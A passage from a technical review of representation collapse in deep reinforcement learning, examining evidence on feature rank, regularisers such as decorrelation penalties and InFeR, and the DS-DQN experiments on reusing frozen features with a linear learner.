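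Research on plasticity, the ability of a network to keep learning new targets, has found similar exceptions. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that feature rank can correlate positively or negatively with plasticity, depending on how the environment gives rewards. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023), tanh networks trained on a series of random labelings of handwritten digits eventually lost plasticity while their feature rank stayed constant. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), networks with CReLU, an activation function that keeps both the positive and the negative part of each input, had the highest effective rank in every setting, including one in which they lost much of their plasticity. The last two results come from supervised learning, so the connection between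 rank and the ability to learn is also poor outside DQNs.

### Collapse without diverging values

A collapsed network may also have runaway value estimates, and those estimates might be what stops it from learning. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing \|Q\| Is Not*, tried to separate the two problems in SAC, the agent with separate actor and critic networks. Their main survey of 234 runs covered five simulated robots, with 2 to 16 updates per step. They stopped a run if the critic's loss exceeded 100 million or the average size of its value estimates exceeded one million. This happened in 30 of the runs within 30,000 steps.

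On HalfCheetah, the critic collapsed at every update rate, but none of the 56 runs diverged. The researchers continued seven runs with 16 updates per step. The median return of these runs rose from about 25 between 20,000 and 30,000 steps to about 426 at 60,000 steps, even though most of the critic's units were dormant. "Recoverable" in the paper's title means that the agent kept improving with a collapsed critic. It does not mean that the features themselves recovered, as they did in the Pong run of Lyle and colleagues.

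The collapse may still have slowed learning. In six pairs of runs, the researchers periodically reinitialised one critic and left the other alone. Over the last 10,000 steps, the agents with reinitialised critics had a median return of 877, compared with 491 for the others. Reinitialising also removes errors in the value estimates, so the improvement may not have come from the features. The critic collapsed at every update rate on HalfCheetah, so the survey has no uncollapsed critics on that task for comparison.

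Four runs on HalfCheetah continued to 200,000 steps. Three finished at or near their best returns. The fourth had reached a return of 932 but ended at −355, and it was the only one whose value estimates had grown into the thousands. This fits the idea that growing value estimates are more dangerous than collapse, but the evidence is from a single run.

Rank had some relation to divergence. On Walker2d with four updates per step, 31 of 64 runs diverged within 80,000 steps. The fall in rank after learning began, measured at 15,000 steps, predicted which runs would diverge about as well as the early growth in value estimates did. The share of dormant units predicted no better than chance. In 14 of 24 diverging runs examined more closely, the rank changed noticeably at about the same time as the value estimates. The HalfCheetah results therefore show that divergence is distinct from dormant units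 and from the initial fall in rank, but not that it is distinct from a continuing fall.

SAC differs from a DQN in ways that could make collapse less harmful. In a DQN, two states with identical features always get the same action. SAC's actor takes the state itself as input and has its own hidden layers, so it can choose different actions for two states even if the critic's features for them are nearly the same. Bu and colleagues measured collapse only in the critic. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets, which limits overestimation.

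The networks were also unusual, with 2,048 units in each hidden layer and no normalisation. When Bu and colleagues used standard-sized networks and smaller batches on Walker2d, none of the 24 runs diverged within 40,000 steps. They also tried DQNs on MinAtar Breakout, but most of those runs ended before the target network's first update. Their SAC results are therefore not enough to determine how well a DQN would learn with collapsed features.

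### What correlations can establish

Some agents with collapsed features score well, so collapse does not always ruin performance. But these agents might have scored even better with more distinct features, so their scores do not prove that collapse was harmless.

A correlation can also be useful for prediction without revealing a cause. Gulcehre and colleagues tried choosing a DQN's learning rate without testing the agents in the game, and measured each method by its regret, the shortfall from the best available choice. After two million updates, choosing the network with the highest effective rank gave an average regret of 0.24, compared with 0.45 for choosing the one with the fewest dead units. After 20 million updates, rank gave 0.40 and dead units gave 0.25. Rank can thus help compare similar ReLU networks at one stage of training, but a researcher would need to know that stage in advance.

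Researchers cannot directly test whether low rank causes low scores, because rank is a result of training and they cannot change it alone. Gulcehre and colleagues call the difference between high-rank and low-rank networks an "average treatment effect", but they sorted the networks by rank after training, and they note that other factors may influence the score. A penalty that raises the rank during training is closer to an experiment, although it may also change the size of the features or the speed of learning.

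## Regularisers tested on the original task

To test whether collapse harms a network, researchers can change its features during training and compare its score with that of an unchanged network. They usually do this with a regulariser, an extra term R that penalises features with some unwanted property:

total loss = L(θ) + λR

L(θ) is the usual DQN loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, the penalty hardly changes the features. If it is too large, training lowers the penalty but makes the predictions less accurate.

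These experiments score each network on the task it trained on, using the head that trained along with its features, so the scores do not measure transfer. A regulariser could raise the score by helping the head and hidden layers train together, yet leave features that a new head cannot use. It could also lower the score while making the features more reusable, if it preserves distinctions that the original task does not need.

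### Decorrelating the units

Mavrin and colleagues penalise covariance between units. For a layer of d units, their term is

R = 2/(d² − d) · Σ_{k>l} cov(k,l)²

With 512 units, the penalty averages over 130,816 pairs. The covariances come from the same batch of 32 transitions that the network uses for its ordinary update, so the penalty needs no extra play. λ was set to 0.01 for every game, as a best guess.

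DQNs trained with the penalty on 49 Atari games reached a median human-normalised score of 70%, compared with 50% for DQNs trained without it. Training lasted 20 million frames, with three runs per game. The lead appeared after about 4 million frames and then widened.

For each game, they also compared the area under the learning curve, which gives credit for learning early as well as for scoring well at the end. The penalty won by more than 5% on 39 games, roughly tied on four and lost on six. Only the losses on Bowling and Battle Zone reached about 10%. Average scores over the last million frames show how much the effect varied:

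| Game | DQN | DQN with decorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Zaxxon | 3,105 | 7,049 |
| Seaquest | 4,217 | 6,636 |
| Breakout | 311 | 338 |
| Pong | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,016 | 913 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |

Three runs are too few to establish the effect on any single game, but 39 wins against six losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages can mislead when a DQN scores close to zero. On Montezuma's Revenge, the penalty increased the area under the curve by more than 15,000%, yet both agents finished with a score of zero. A few points scored earlier in training would be enough to produce such a figure.

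Mavrin and colleagues also added the penalty to QR-DQN, with λ = 25, a value they chose using Seaquest. QR-DQN did more than 5% better with the penalty than without it on 34 games, came within 5% on ten and did worse on five. They then tried other values of λ on games where the penalty had reduced performance. On Frostbite, reducing λ to 0.01 turned a loss of about 25% into a gain of 42%. On Battle Zone, the ordinary DQN did better with λ = 10⁻⁸ than without the penalty.

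They conclude that a poor choice of λ caused the losses, not the method itself. However, retuning λ only for the losing games favours the penalty, because with so few runs a new value may win by luck. The Battle Zone result is especially doubtful because its λ is a million times smaller than the standard one, so the network may have differed little from an ordinary DQN. The comparison that uses a single λ for all games is therefore more reliable.

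The penalty changed the features. With it, covariance levelled off before 2 million frames, compared with about 6 million in the ordinary DQN. After training on Seaquest, Mavrin and colleagues examined the 50 units with the largest variance, using the million states in the replay buffer. Many of these units rose and fell together in the ordinary DQN, which suggests that some were redundant, but few did in the decorrelated network.

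Mavrin, Graves and Chan later tested the Gramian version, which needs less computation and calculates the penalty from inner products between states. It learned faster than DQN on 40 of the 49 games and had about the same median score as the original penalty.

The two papers describe the decorrelated features on Seaquest differently. In six sampled screens, Mavrin and colleagues saw only one of the 50 units strongly active at a time, and fewer units active overall than in the ordinary DQN. Across a million states, Mavrin, Graves and Chan found that decorrelation made the features denser, with more non-zero outputs. Both findings could be true if a few units respond strongly while many others respond weakly.

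### Other explanations for the higher scores

Mavrin and colleagues attribute the improvement to decorrelation. The timing is consistent with this, since the covariance had levelled off before the lead in score became large. But covariance also depends on the size of the features, so a network can reduce the penalty without decorrelating its features, by shrinking them and enlarging its head weights.

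Something like this may have happened on Seaquest, where the Gramian version made the feature vectors shorter. Mavrin, Graves and Chan also found that the gradients of the ordinary DQN's last layer grew during training, mainly because of larger features rather than larger prediction errors.

The size of the features affects how quickly different parts of the network learn. Mavrin, Graves and Chan used Adam, an optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the same amount however large its gradients are. If the features halve and the head weights double, a step in the head changes the predictions half as much as before and a step in the hidden layers changes them twice as much, so the hidden layers account for more of the learning.

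That shift could raise scores by itself. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* reports that an ordinary DQN with no penalty on correlation scored better on MinAtar when its hidden layers had a higher learning rate than its head.

A decorrelation penalty can also shrink the features, so a better score with the penalty does not prove that decorrelation caused the gain. A useful control would shrink the features by the same amount but leave them correlated. If the control network improved just as much, decorrelation would not be needed to explain the gain.

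### Balancing the singular values

Kumar and colleagues designed a penalty to prevent loss of rank. Effective rank is a whole number that changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot optimise it directly. They penalise the gap between the largest and smallest singular values of the feature matrix for each batch instead:

R = σ_max² − σ_min²

λ was set to 0.001. The regularisation term is zero only when all the singular values are equal, which gives the highest possible effective rank. However, its gradient acts only on the largest and smallest singular values.

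This penalty also depends on the size of the features. The three-state example with singular values 31, 1 and 1 has a penalty of 961 − 1 = 960. Making all the features ten times smaller reduces it to 9.6 without changing the effective rank.

With the penalty, the rank in the offline grid world declined gradually at first and then levelled off instead of collapsing, much as it does in supervised learning. On Atari, the penalty generally raised the rank.

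Kumar and colleagues tested the regulariser's effect on scores in 16 Atari games, using 5% of the recorded transitions. Offline DQN improved on all 16, with a median gain of 74.5%. Conservative Q-learning improved on 11, with a median gain of 14.1%. Ordinary DQN does badly on small fixed datasets, so a large percentage gain may amount to few points. The smaller gain for conservative Q-learning might also mean that it and the regulariser partly solve the same problem, such as excessive value estimates.

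In online agents that made many updates per step, the penalty improved Rainbow's median score by 20.6% but reduced DQN's by 11.5%. If low rank were the main obstacle in both agents, raising it should have helped both, unless the penalty harmed DQN in some other way. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their penalty treats a symptom without removing the root cause.

### Preserving the initial features

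In their work on capacity loss, Lyle and colleagues take a less direct approach called Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR). They add k linear heads to the network's features and record what these heads output before training. The network then has to keep reproducing those outputs, multiplied by a constant β:

R = Σᵢ ( gᵢ(s;θ) − β gᵢ(s;θ₀) )²

Here gᵢ is the output of extra head i, θ₀ holds the initial parameters, and the sum runs over the k heads. The states come from the replay buffer. The main experiments use ten heads, β = 100 and λ = 0.1. The extra heads do not choose actions.

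The recorded outputs differ between states, so a network that gives every state the same features cannot reproduce them. Ten independent sets of outputs require a rank of at least 10, far below the 512 directions available. The factor of 100 amplifies differences present at the start. It may also enlarge the features, and that alone could raise the feature rank.

Lyle and colleagues added InFeR to Rainbow and trained it on all 57 Atari games for 200 million frames. InFeR improved scores overall, mostly on games where ordinary Rainbow played far worse than humans. The gain on Montezuma's Revenge was particularly large.

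InFeR brought a similar gain to Double DQN, which otherwise never earned a reward in Montezuma's Revenge. With InFeR, Double DQN overtook ordinary Rainbow during the last 40 million frames, even though it explored only through an ε-greedy rule. Lyle and colleagues infer that poor features, as well as poor exploration, hold agents back when rewards are rare. But an agent has to reach a reward before it can learn from it, so InFeR may also have changed which actions the agent tried.

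The benefit is less clear where rewards are frequent. InFeR improved double DQN only slightly on average across games, with significant gains only where rewards were rare. It slowed Rainbow's learning in some games, including Asteroids and James Bond. This pattern fits the finding that features collapse most consistently when rewards are rare, because preserving features helps less when they are not collapsing.

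Lyle and colleagues then tested whether InFeR works by preserving random features that the last layer can use directly. They gave Rainbow's last layer the outputs of a separate random network alongside its own features, but Rainbow's scores stayed about the same. The extra features probably raised the feature rank of that layer's input, and could not have lowered it, so a higher rank was not enough to improve play. InFeR's benefit must depend on how it changes learning in the hidden layers.

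The other explanation was that InFeR limits how far the whole network can drift from its initial state. This could prevent collapse but also leave the network too little freedom to learn a complicated game. To test this, the researchers doubled the width of the last hidden layer and retrained on the games where InFeR had done harm. The disadvantage shrank, disappeared or turned into an advantage. The smaller network apparently lacked the capacity both to preserve its initial features and to learn the game.

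These tests give more evidence about the cause than the scores alone, but they do not isolate the effect of rank. InFeR tended to raise the feature rank, though not in every game. It also reduced the error on new targets in the experiment with handwritten digits, so part of the gain could come from a generally better ability to keep learning.

### Separating consecutive states

The *DR3* paper by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposes a penalty against co-adaptation, in which the features of consecutive states align. For a network whose features depend only on the state, the penalty is the average of

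R = φ(s)·φ(s′)

over the recorded transitions. ReLU features cannot be negative, so the lowest possible value is zero, which requires that no unit is active in both states.

The earlier calculation for a linear learner shows why the penalty might help. When the agent takes the same action in both states, each update reduces the error in proportion to ‖φ(s)‖² − γ φ(s)·φ(s′). If both feature vectors have length 1, their cosine is 0.99 and γ is 0.99, this expression is about 0.02. If the penalty lowers the cosine to 0.5, the expression rises to about 0.5, so the error shrinks roughly 25 times as fast. But halving the length of both vectors while the cosine stays at 0.99 also reduces the penalty, to a quarter of its original value. The expression then falls to about 0.005, and learning slows.

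Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues report that adding the penalty to existing offline methods improves scores and makes training more stable on Atari games and other tasks. The penalty does not compare states that are far apart in an episode, so it would not directly stop two such states from getting the same features.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods often change the training procedure or the network itself. SCORER, the method in the paper on Stackelberg coupling, trains the hidden layers and the head with separate losses. The head minimises the mean squared error as usual. The hidden layers minimise the variance of the errors δ across a batch of n transitions:

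(1/n) Σ δᵢ² − ( (1/n) Σ δᵢ )²

If every prediction is too low by 1, the variance of the errors is zero and only the head adjusts. If half the predictions are too low by 1 and half are too high by 1, the variance is 1 and the hidden layers adjust too. The hidden layers therefore learn to correct differences between the errors, while the head also corrects the error that all the predictions share.

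The name comes from a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The head is the leader and learns more slowly. In the MinAtar experiments, its learning rate was one fifth of the hidden layers' rate. The paper's proof of convergence requires, among other conditions, that this ratio approach zero during training. In the experiments, both learning rates decrease on the same schedule, so the ratio stays at one fifth and the proof does not cover these agents.

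With 30 runs per game, SCORER raised DQN's final score in MinAtar Breakout from about 19 to about 65. It also improved DQN in Space Invaders, but made little difference in Asterix and Freeway. PQN, which plays many copies of a game at once, gained much less from SCORER. On five full Atari games, SCORER improved PQN in Phoenix and Qbert and matched it in the other three.

These gains do not increase with the similarity between states. Among the three MinAtar games that Sathish and colleagues measured, Breakout had the lowest average correlation between states and Asterix the highest. If similar features were the main obstacle, we would expect SCORER to help more in Asterix than in Breakout. The comparison is only suggestive, because the networks came from different experiments and Asterix may leave less room for improvement.

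Other tests support the way SCORER divides training between the head and the hidden layers. Swapping their roles made the agent score far worse than an ordinary DQN. Training the hidden layers on the squared error instead of its variance also reduced the benefit. The higher effective rank of SCORER's features could therefore be a result of better training rather than its cause.

*Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* changes the features with a new layer instead of an added loss. The layer divides the outputs z of the network into groups and applies a softmax within each group:

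φ(g,v) = exp( z(g,v)/τ ) / Σᵤ exp( z(g,u)/τ )

Here g is the group, v is the position within it, and u runs over all the positions. The outputs of each group are positive and add up to 1. Lowering the temperature τ makes one output dominate its group.

This prevents the features from shrinking to zero, but it does not force different states to have different features. For example, if every group gave equal outputs in every state, the rank would be 1. The fixed sums also limit the rank. With 128 groups of four, the layer has 512 outputs but at most 385 independent directions.

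On simulated humanoid robots, a simplicial embedding layer helped actor-critic agents learn faster and raised the effective rank of the actor's features. It helped most when added to the actor and less when added only to the critic. In PQN, which has no actor, it helped in a few games but gave no consistent improvement. Most of the evidence for simplicial embeddings therefore comes from agents quite unlike a DQN.

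Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, return to decorrelating units, also in agents for simulated robots. These agents train their features to predict the features of the next state. The researchers add a penalty that resembles unit decorrelation but leaves out the subtraction of means:

R = 1/(d(d−1)) · Σ_{k≠l} [ 1/(n−1) · Σₛ φₖ(s) φₗ(s) ]²

A second term penalises any unit whose standard deviation falls below a threshold. This discourages the network from reducing the first term by shrinking its features.

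They do not subtract the means because, according to the theory of this kind of prediction, the best features include a component that is the same in every state, and subtracting each unit's mean removes it. But subtracting the mean inside a penalty only excludes that component from the penalty and leaves it in the features. The penalty without subtraction is stricter, because two units with non-zero means can be penalised even if they vary independently. The theory alone therefore does not show that leaving out the subtraction preserves more information.

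The experiments cover 11 robot tasks. With 20 updates per step, the method raised the overall score of TD7, an actor-critic agent, by about 22%. On seven difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, the normalised score rose from 1.02 to 1.32. These gains, like the offline results of Kumar and colleagues, come from training that reuses data heavily, where features are especially likely to degrade.

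### Repairing a collapsed network

All these methods shape the features while the network learns, so experiments with them test whether a regulariser can prevent collapse. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) tested whether an added loss could repair a network that had already collapsed. They used small language transformers, not Q-networks. A transformer processes text as tokens, or pieces of words, and collapse here meant that the tokens of a text had nearly identical representations.

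Hofmann and Mäder caused the collapse by reducing the skip connections to 2% of their normal strength. They then continued training copies of eight collapsed networks with five versions of an added loss designed to make the tokens more distinct. None of the copies recovered. The added loss was not simply too weak, since one version had a gradient about 9% as large as that of the main loss. But almost none of the added loss's gradient reached the weights that determine how tokens influence each other.

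Gradually restoring the skip connections allowed the rank to recover in all eight networks, and in ten more when the experiment was repeated. When a short burst of high learning rates caused the collapse instead, with the skip connections intact, some networks recovered without treatment. After their rank recovered, the networks still predicted text worse than healthy ones.

Hofmann and Mäder do not claim that added losses fail to repair rank collapse in general, and their result does not carry over directly to DQNs, because the standard Atari network has only a few layers and no mechanism by which tokens influence each other. But if every ReLU unit in the last hidden layer is dead, neither ordinary training nor a penalty on the features can revive those units, though the same penalty might have prevented the collapse if applied from the start.

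## A linear learner trained on frozen features

The experiments with regularisers scored each network with its own head. Sathish, Goyal and Diddigi tested the claim about reuse directly by discarding the head, freezing the features and timing how long a linear learner took to learn from them.

They argue that a head can compensate for very similar features only if it trains along with them. The head then has all of training to find the large weights it needs, and the hidden layers can help by moving two states' features apart when the head is slow to correct an error.

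A new linear learner starts from zero weights, and its features stay fixed during training. If the argument is right, two networks with equal scores on the source task can differ greatly in how useful their features are to this learner, and the network with the lower state correlation should have the more useful features.

### How DS-DQN works

Sathish and colleagues call their method Distinguishable States DQN, or DS-DQN. It minimises

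L(θ) + λ · average of corr( φ(s), φ(u) )

L(θ) is the usual DQN loss, and the average runs over pairs of sampled states. The correlation is the signed Pearson correlation between the two states' feature vectors. It does not depend on the head's weights, so the penalty trains only the hidden layers. The coefficient λ starts at zero, so the network begins as an ordinary DQN. After each episode, λ rises by a fixed amount, up to a maximum λ_max, which gradually increases the pressure to separate states.

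A Pearson correlation lies between −1 and 1, which limits how much accuracy the network can lose to reduce the penalty and still lower its total loss. With λ_max = 0.01, one of the settings tested, lowering the average correlation from 1 to 0 reduces the loss by 0.01. An error of 0.1 in every prediction would cancel that gain. The penalty therefore mainly selects among features that predict about equally well. The correlation also ignores the length of the feature vectors, so the network cannot lower the penalty by shrinking its features, which it can do with the covariance penalty of Mavrin and colleagues.

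The general version of the algorithm draws pairs of states at random. In their experiments, Sathish and colleagues instead used k-means clustering to sort the raw states into k groups of similar inputs, with k = 25 in the main experiments. They took one state from each group and averaged the correlation over pairs of these states. Two states with almost identical inputs usually fall into the same group, so the penalty rarely applies to that pair, and the network can still generalise from one to the other.

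The drawback is that distance between raw inputs determines which states count as different. In Mountain Car, the groups would differ mainly in position unless the researcher rescaled the inputs. Two states with the car in the same place but moving in opposite directions would often share a group, although they usually need opposite actions.

After training the network, the researchers kept its best-performing version and trained a linear Q-learner on the frozen features, without a replay buffer or target network.

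### The experiments and their average results

The comparison covers Lunar Lander, Mountain Car and three MinAtar games. The baseline is an ordinary DQN with the same architecture and hyperparameters. For each method and task, Sathish and colleagues trained five networks and ran the linear learner ten times on each network's features. They counted the episodes until the learner met an exit condition, detailed in the paper's accompanying code. If the learner never met it, they recorded the maximum number of episodes.

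In Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, the target task moves the goal by a small random amount. In the MinAtar games, the researchers treat each new start of the game as a new task.

| Task | Episode limit | Mean episodes, DS-DQN features | Mean episodes, DQN features | State correlation in DS-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 10,000 | 2,372 | 4,602 | 0.155 |
| Mountain Car | 5,000 | 1,125 | 1,672 | 0.935 |
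| Breakout | 10,000 | 2,067 | 2,440 | 0.028 |
| Space Invaders | 10,000 | 1,875 | 6,017 | 0.084 |
| Asterix | 30,000 | 4,879 | 29,950 | −0.016 |

The linear learner needed fewer episodes on average with DS-DQN features in all five tasks. On the source tasks, the two methods had performed about equally well, and neither learned consistently faster. This is expected from the argument, since a difference between the two sets of features may not affect performance until a new head is trained on them.

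The gain also tended to be larger where the correlation fell more. In Asterix and Space Invaders, the penalty reduced the correlation from above 0.95 to below 0.1, and DQN features took about six and three times as many episodes, respectively, as DS-DQN features. In the other three tasks, the correlation fell by 0.4 or less, and DQN features took 1.2 to 1.9 times as many episodes. There are only five tasks, and they differ in many other ways, but a benefit unrelated to correlation would not obviously produce this pattern.

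Sathish and colleagues also ran the linear learner on the raw inputs, with three trials per task, and it reached the episode limit every time. Ordinary DQN features were therefore much better than raw inputs in four of the tasks, and Asterix was the only task where they hardly helped.

Raw inputs are a weak baseline, though. In MinAtar, each input shows whether a certain kind of object is in a certain cell. A linear function adds a fixed amount for each object in each cell, so it cannot represent that a ball in column 3 is good only if the paddle is there too. Almost any hidden layer would provide some features that combine inputs in this way.

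### Results for individual networks

Sathish and colleagues report averages over 50 random runs, ten on each of five networks. Runs on the same network share its features, so each method has only five independent sets of features per task, and one bad network can dominate the mean. The results for individual networks can also be compared by their medians, and by pairing each DS-DQN network with each DQN network and counting how many of the 25 pairs the DS-DQN network wins.

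| Task | Median episodes, DS-DQN | Median episodes, DQN | Matches won by DS-DQN, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 2,164 | 3,161 | 21 |
| Mountain Car | 595 | 157 | 12 |
| Breakout | 2,203 | 2,417 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 1,551 | 4,699 | 24 |
| Asterix | 3,936 | 30,000 | 25 |

If the penalty made no difference, DS-DQN would win about half the matches, and a result at least as lopsided as the one in Asterix, in either direction, would occur 0.8% of the time. The figure is 1.6% for Space Invaders, 10% for Lunar Lander and 42% for Breakout. The evidence is good for Asterix and Space Invaders and suggestive for Lunar Lander, where one network that needed 9,031 episodes accounts for about half of the difference in means. The small gap in Breakout could easily be luck, but it is still compatible with the argument because Breakout had the least correlated DQN features.

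The episode limit makes the two clear results look smaller than they are. On four of the five DQN networks for Asterix, all ten linear learners ran out of episodes. On the fifth, the average was 29,750, so at least one learner succeeded. Without the limit, the mean for DQN features might have been far above 29,950. All ten learners also ran out of episodes on one of the DQN networks for Space Invaders.

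The results for Mountain Car are mixed. The linear learner needed 73, 79, 157, 3,049 and 5,000 episodes on the features of the five DQN networks, and 53, 458, 595, 1,257 and 3,260 on those of the DS-DQN networks. The mean is lower for DS-DQN only because of the two worst DQN networks. The average state correlation in DQN was 0.999, yet the linear learner learned quickly on the features of three of the five networks, so a very high correlation does not always prevent linear reuse.

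One possible reason is that Pearson correlation discards the length of the feature vectors. The features (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) have a pairwise correlation of 1, but a linear learner can assign them values in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. If the length of a network's feature vectors varies with the car's position, for example, a linear learner could use that length even when all the vectors point in almost the same direction.

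The penalty may also have had little chance to help in Mountain Car, since it only reduced the correlation to 0.935. The paper gives a single correlation for each method and task, so it is unclear whether the two bad DQN networks had more correlated features than the three good ones. With ten networks per task, the researchers could have compared each network's feature correlation with the number of episodes the linear learner needed. That would have tested the proposed mechanism more directly than comparing two training methods, which may differ in more than correlation.

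Counting in episodes also adds some uncertainty. A MinAtar game usually ends when the player dies, so an agent that survives longer gets more steps and more updates from each episode. Two learners with the same episode count may have seen quite different amounts of data.

### New starts of the same game

Calling each start of a MinAtar game a new task stretches the meaning of transfer, because the linear learner is relearning the source task. The rules, the rewards and the range of situations stay the same. In *MinAtar*, the games vary through randomly repeated actions and through objects that appear at random places, such as the enemies and treasure that enter from the sides of the screen in Asterix. But the source network was trained on the same variation in every episode.

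This makes the three games good evidence about the role of the head, though not about transfer. The discarded head was a linear function of the frozen features, so if the DQN could play Asterix well enough to meet the exit condition, there must be linear weights on those features that meet it. The linear learners failed to find them in 30,000 episodes. Lost information cannot explain this failure, so the likely cause is slow or unstable learning.

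The experiments do not compare DS-DQN with the obvious alternative of keeping the old head. On an unchanged game, a learner that starts from the old weights plays as well as the source network without further training. When the goal moves only slightly, as in the two control tasks, the old weights would probably be a good starting point too. DS-DQN would be most useful on a task that differs enough to make the old head a bad starting point but for which the old features still suffice. The MinAtar experiments do not test this, and the control tasks do so only for small changes.

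New starts also cannot reveal distinctions that the source task made unnecessary. In the grid world with a moving goal, two cells had the same action values at first but needed different ones after the goal moved. A similar test in MinAtar would have to change the rules or rewards, for instance by making the agent avoid the treasure it used to collect.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Sathish and colleagues varied λ_max and the number of clusters in Lunar Lander, with three networks for each combination:

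| λ_max | Clusters | Episodes needed on each network | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 25 | 3,062; 1,772; 5,335 | 3,390 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 2,351; 1,292; 1,815 | 1,819 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 1,246; 2,740; 5,413 | 3,133 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 1,246; 1,029; 2,740 | 1,671 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2,473; 2,265; 1,793 | 2,177 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1,098; no result; 10,000 | – |

The combination of 0.01 and 25 clusters appears twice. Two of the three results are the same in both rows, but the remaining one is 5,413 in one row and 1,029 in the other. The paper does not explain the difference. 25 clusters did worse than 50 if the correct figure is 5,413, but better if it is 1,029. Sathish and colleagues chose 25 to balance convergence against training time, since 50 clusters took much longer to compute. They rejected 10 because its results were unreliable, but that row also has a different λ_max, so the number of clusters may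 not be the cause.

Some of these DS-DQN networks did no better than ordinary ones. One result, 5,413 episodes, is worse than the results for four of the five DQN networks in the main experiment. Chance also has a large effect after the features are fixed. On the network with a mean of 5,335 episodes, the standard deviation across the ten linear runs was 4,261. With a limit of 10,000 episodes, a spread that wide means that some learners finished early while others came close to the limit or reached it.

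DS-DQN also had an advantage in tuning. The researchers could compare its settings by how well a linear learner did in Lunar Lander afterwards, but they didn't do the same for the ordinary DQN. Stopping the ordinary DQN's training earlier or changing its learning rate might also have produced more reusable features.

The experiments include no sweep over the linear learner's own learning rate. Doubling the length of the feature vectors has the same effect on an update to the current state's value as quadrupling the learning rate. If the two methods produce feature vectors of different lengths, a single rate could suit one and be far too high or too low for the other. For comparison, the experiments in *MinAtar* used 30 runs for each agent and game, and repeated them across a wide range of learning rates.

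### Other ways to fit a linear head

Sathish and colleagues did not try centring the features of an ordinary DQN or fitting the head by least squares, though either might have been enough. They also did not test features from an untrained network, which would separate the benefit of training from that of having a layer of nonlinear combinations.

Work on other kinds of networks includes such controls. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) tests whether the frozen features of robot-control models can predict a measure of success. Before fitting a linear function, the researchers standardise the features so that each unit has zero mean and equal variance across the training data. They choose the regularisation strength by cross-validation, compare the result with random projections, and test on tasks that were absent from the fitting data. A similar protocol for DQN features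 would separate several explanations that the DS-DQN experiments cannot distinguish.

In *Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Mankowitz and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment close to the missing least-squares test. They paused a DQN's training on the Atari games Breakout and Q\*bert every three million steps and used least squares to fit a new last layer to the current features. The agent played 20 games with this layer, and then they put the old one back and continued training.

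Without regularisation, the new layers performed badly. Levine and colleagues found that the matrices in the calculation were ill-conditioned, possibly because so many features were zero (96% by the end of training on Breakout). Least squares alone is therefore not a reliable fix, because small errors in the data can cause large errors in the weights along directions in which the feature vectors have almost no component.

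Regularisation solved most of the problem. One version pulled the weights towards zero and was competitive with the DQN on Breakout. Another, which worked better across the two games, pulled them towards the old head:

w = (A + κI)⁻¹ (b + κ w_old)

Here A is the average product of the feature vectors with themselves, b is the average product of the features with their targets, and κ sets the strength of the pull. This form is for regression on bootstrapped targets; the researchers also used a related method that solves for the values of a fixed policy. Averaged over 16 checks during training, refitted layers with κ = 1 scored about 279 on Breakout, compared with 240 for the DQN's own head. On Q\*bert, they scored 8,278 and the DQN scored 8,195. With κ reduced to 10⁻⁷, the average was still 256 on Breakout but only 4,744 on Q\*bert.

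These layers had major advantages over the linear learner of Sathish and colleagues. They trained on the replay buffer of a DQN that had already learned the game, the better form of regularisation used the old weights, and the task stayed the same. Still, the results suggest that DQN features can support a good linear head if the fitting method is suitable.

Levine and colleagues also compared least squares with Adam, a gradient-based optimiser, on Breakout. At one check, least squares improved the DQN's score by 21 points. Adam with batches of 32 transitions reduced it by 46 points with the pull towards the old weights and by 96 points without it. With batches of 4,096, Adam did almost as well as least squares. Noisy updates from small batches can therefore ruin a head even when the features are adequate. The learner in the DS-DQN experiments updates from one transition at a time, which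 may explain part of its trouble with DQN features.

### Earlier linear agents on Atari

Linear learners had played the full Atari games for years, with hand-designed features, before Sathish and colleagues published what they believe is the first successful use of linear function approximation on complex games like Atari. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari test bed, includes results for linear agents with several feature sets. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) reports results for linear agents trained on the full version of Asterix, using 28,672 features taken from the screen.

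The most important precedent is *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015), which Sathish and colleagues cite. Liang and colleagues wanted to find out how much of DQN's success came from learning features for each game and how much from assumptions built into the network. Convolutional filters, for example, respond to the same pattern anywhere on the screen. They built similar assumptions into fixed features and trained only a linear function on top.

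They began by dividing the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and recording which of 128 colours appear in each one. These features describe absolute positions, but in many games the relative positions of objects matter more. A second set, B-PROS, therefore records which pairs of colours appear at which offset from each other anywhere on the screen, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one. A third set, B-PROST, adds pairs between the current screen and the one five frames earlier, which lets the learner detect movement. The last, Blob-PROST, replaces single pixels with connected patches of colour as a crude way of detecting objects. It has 114,702,400 possible features, but most never occur.

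Liang and colleagues used Sarsa(λ) as the learning rule. Unlike Q-learning, Sarsa bootstraps from the action that the agent actually takes next. The λ means that each error also corrects the values of earlier steps, by an amount that shrinks with their distance; it is unrelated to the strength of a penalty. They chose Sarsa partly because linear Q-learning is more likely to diverge, in theory and on Atari. The failures on DQN features in Asterix could therefore be due in part to Q-learning, and repeating the experiment with Sarsa would help to settle this.

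Each agent trained for 200 million frames, with 24 runs per game. The middle run of Blob-PROST beat DQN's published score in 21 of 49 games, and its best run did so in 32. Results on the full versions of the three games that Sathish and colleagues used were mixed:

| Game | B-PROST | Blob-PROST | DQN |
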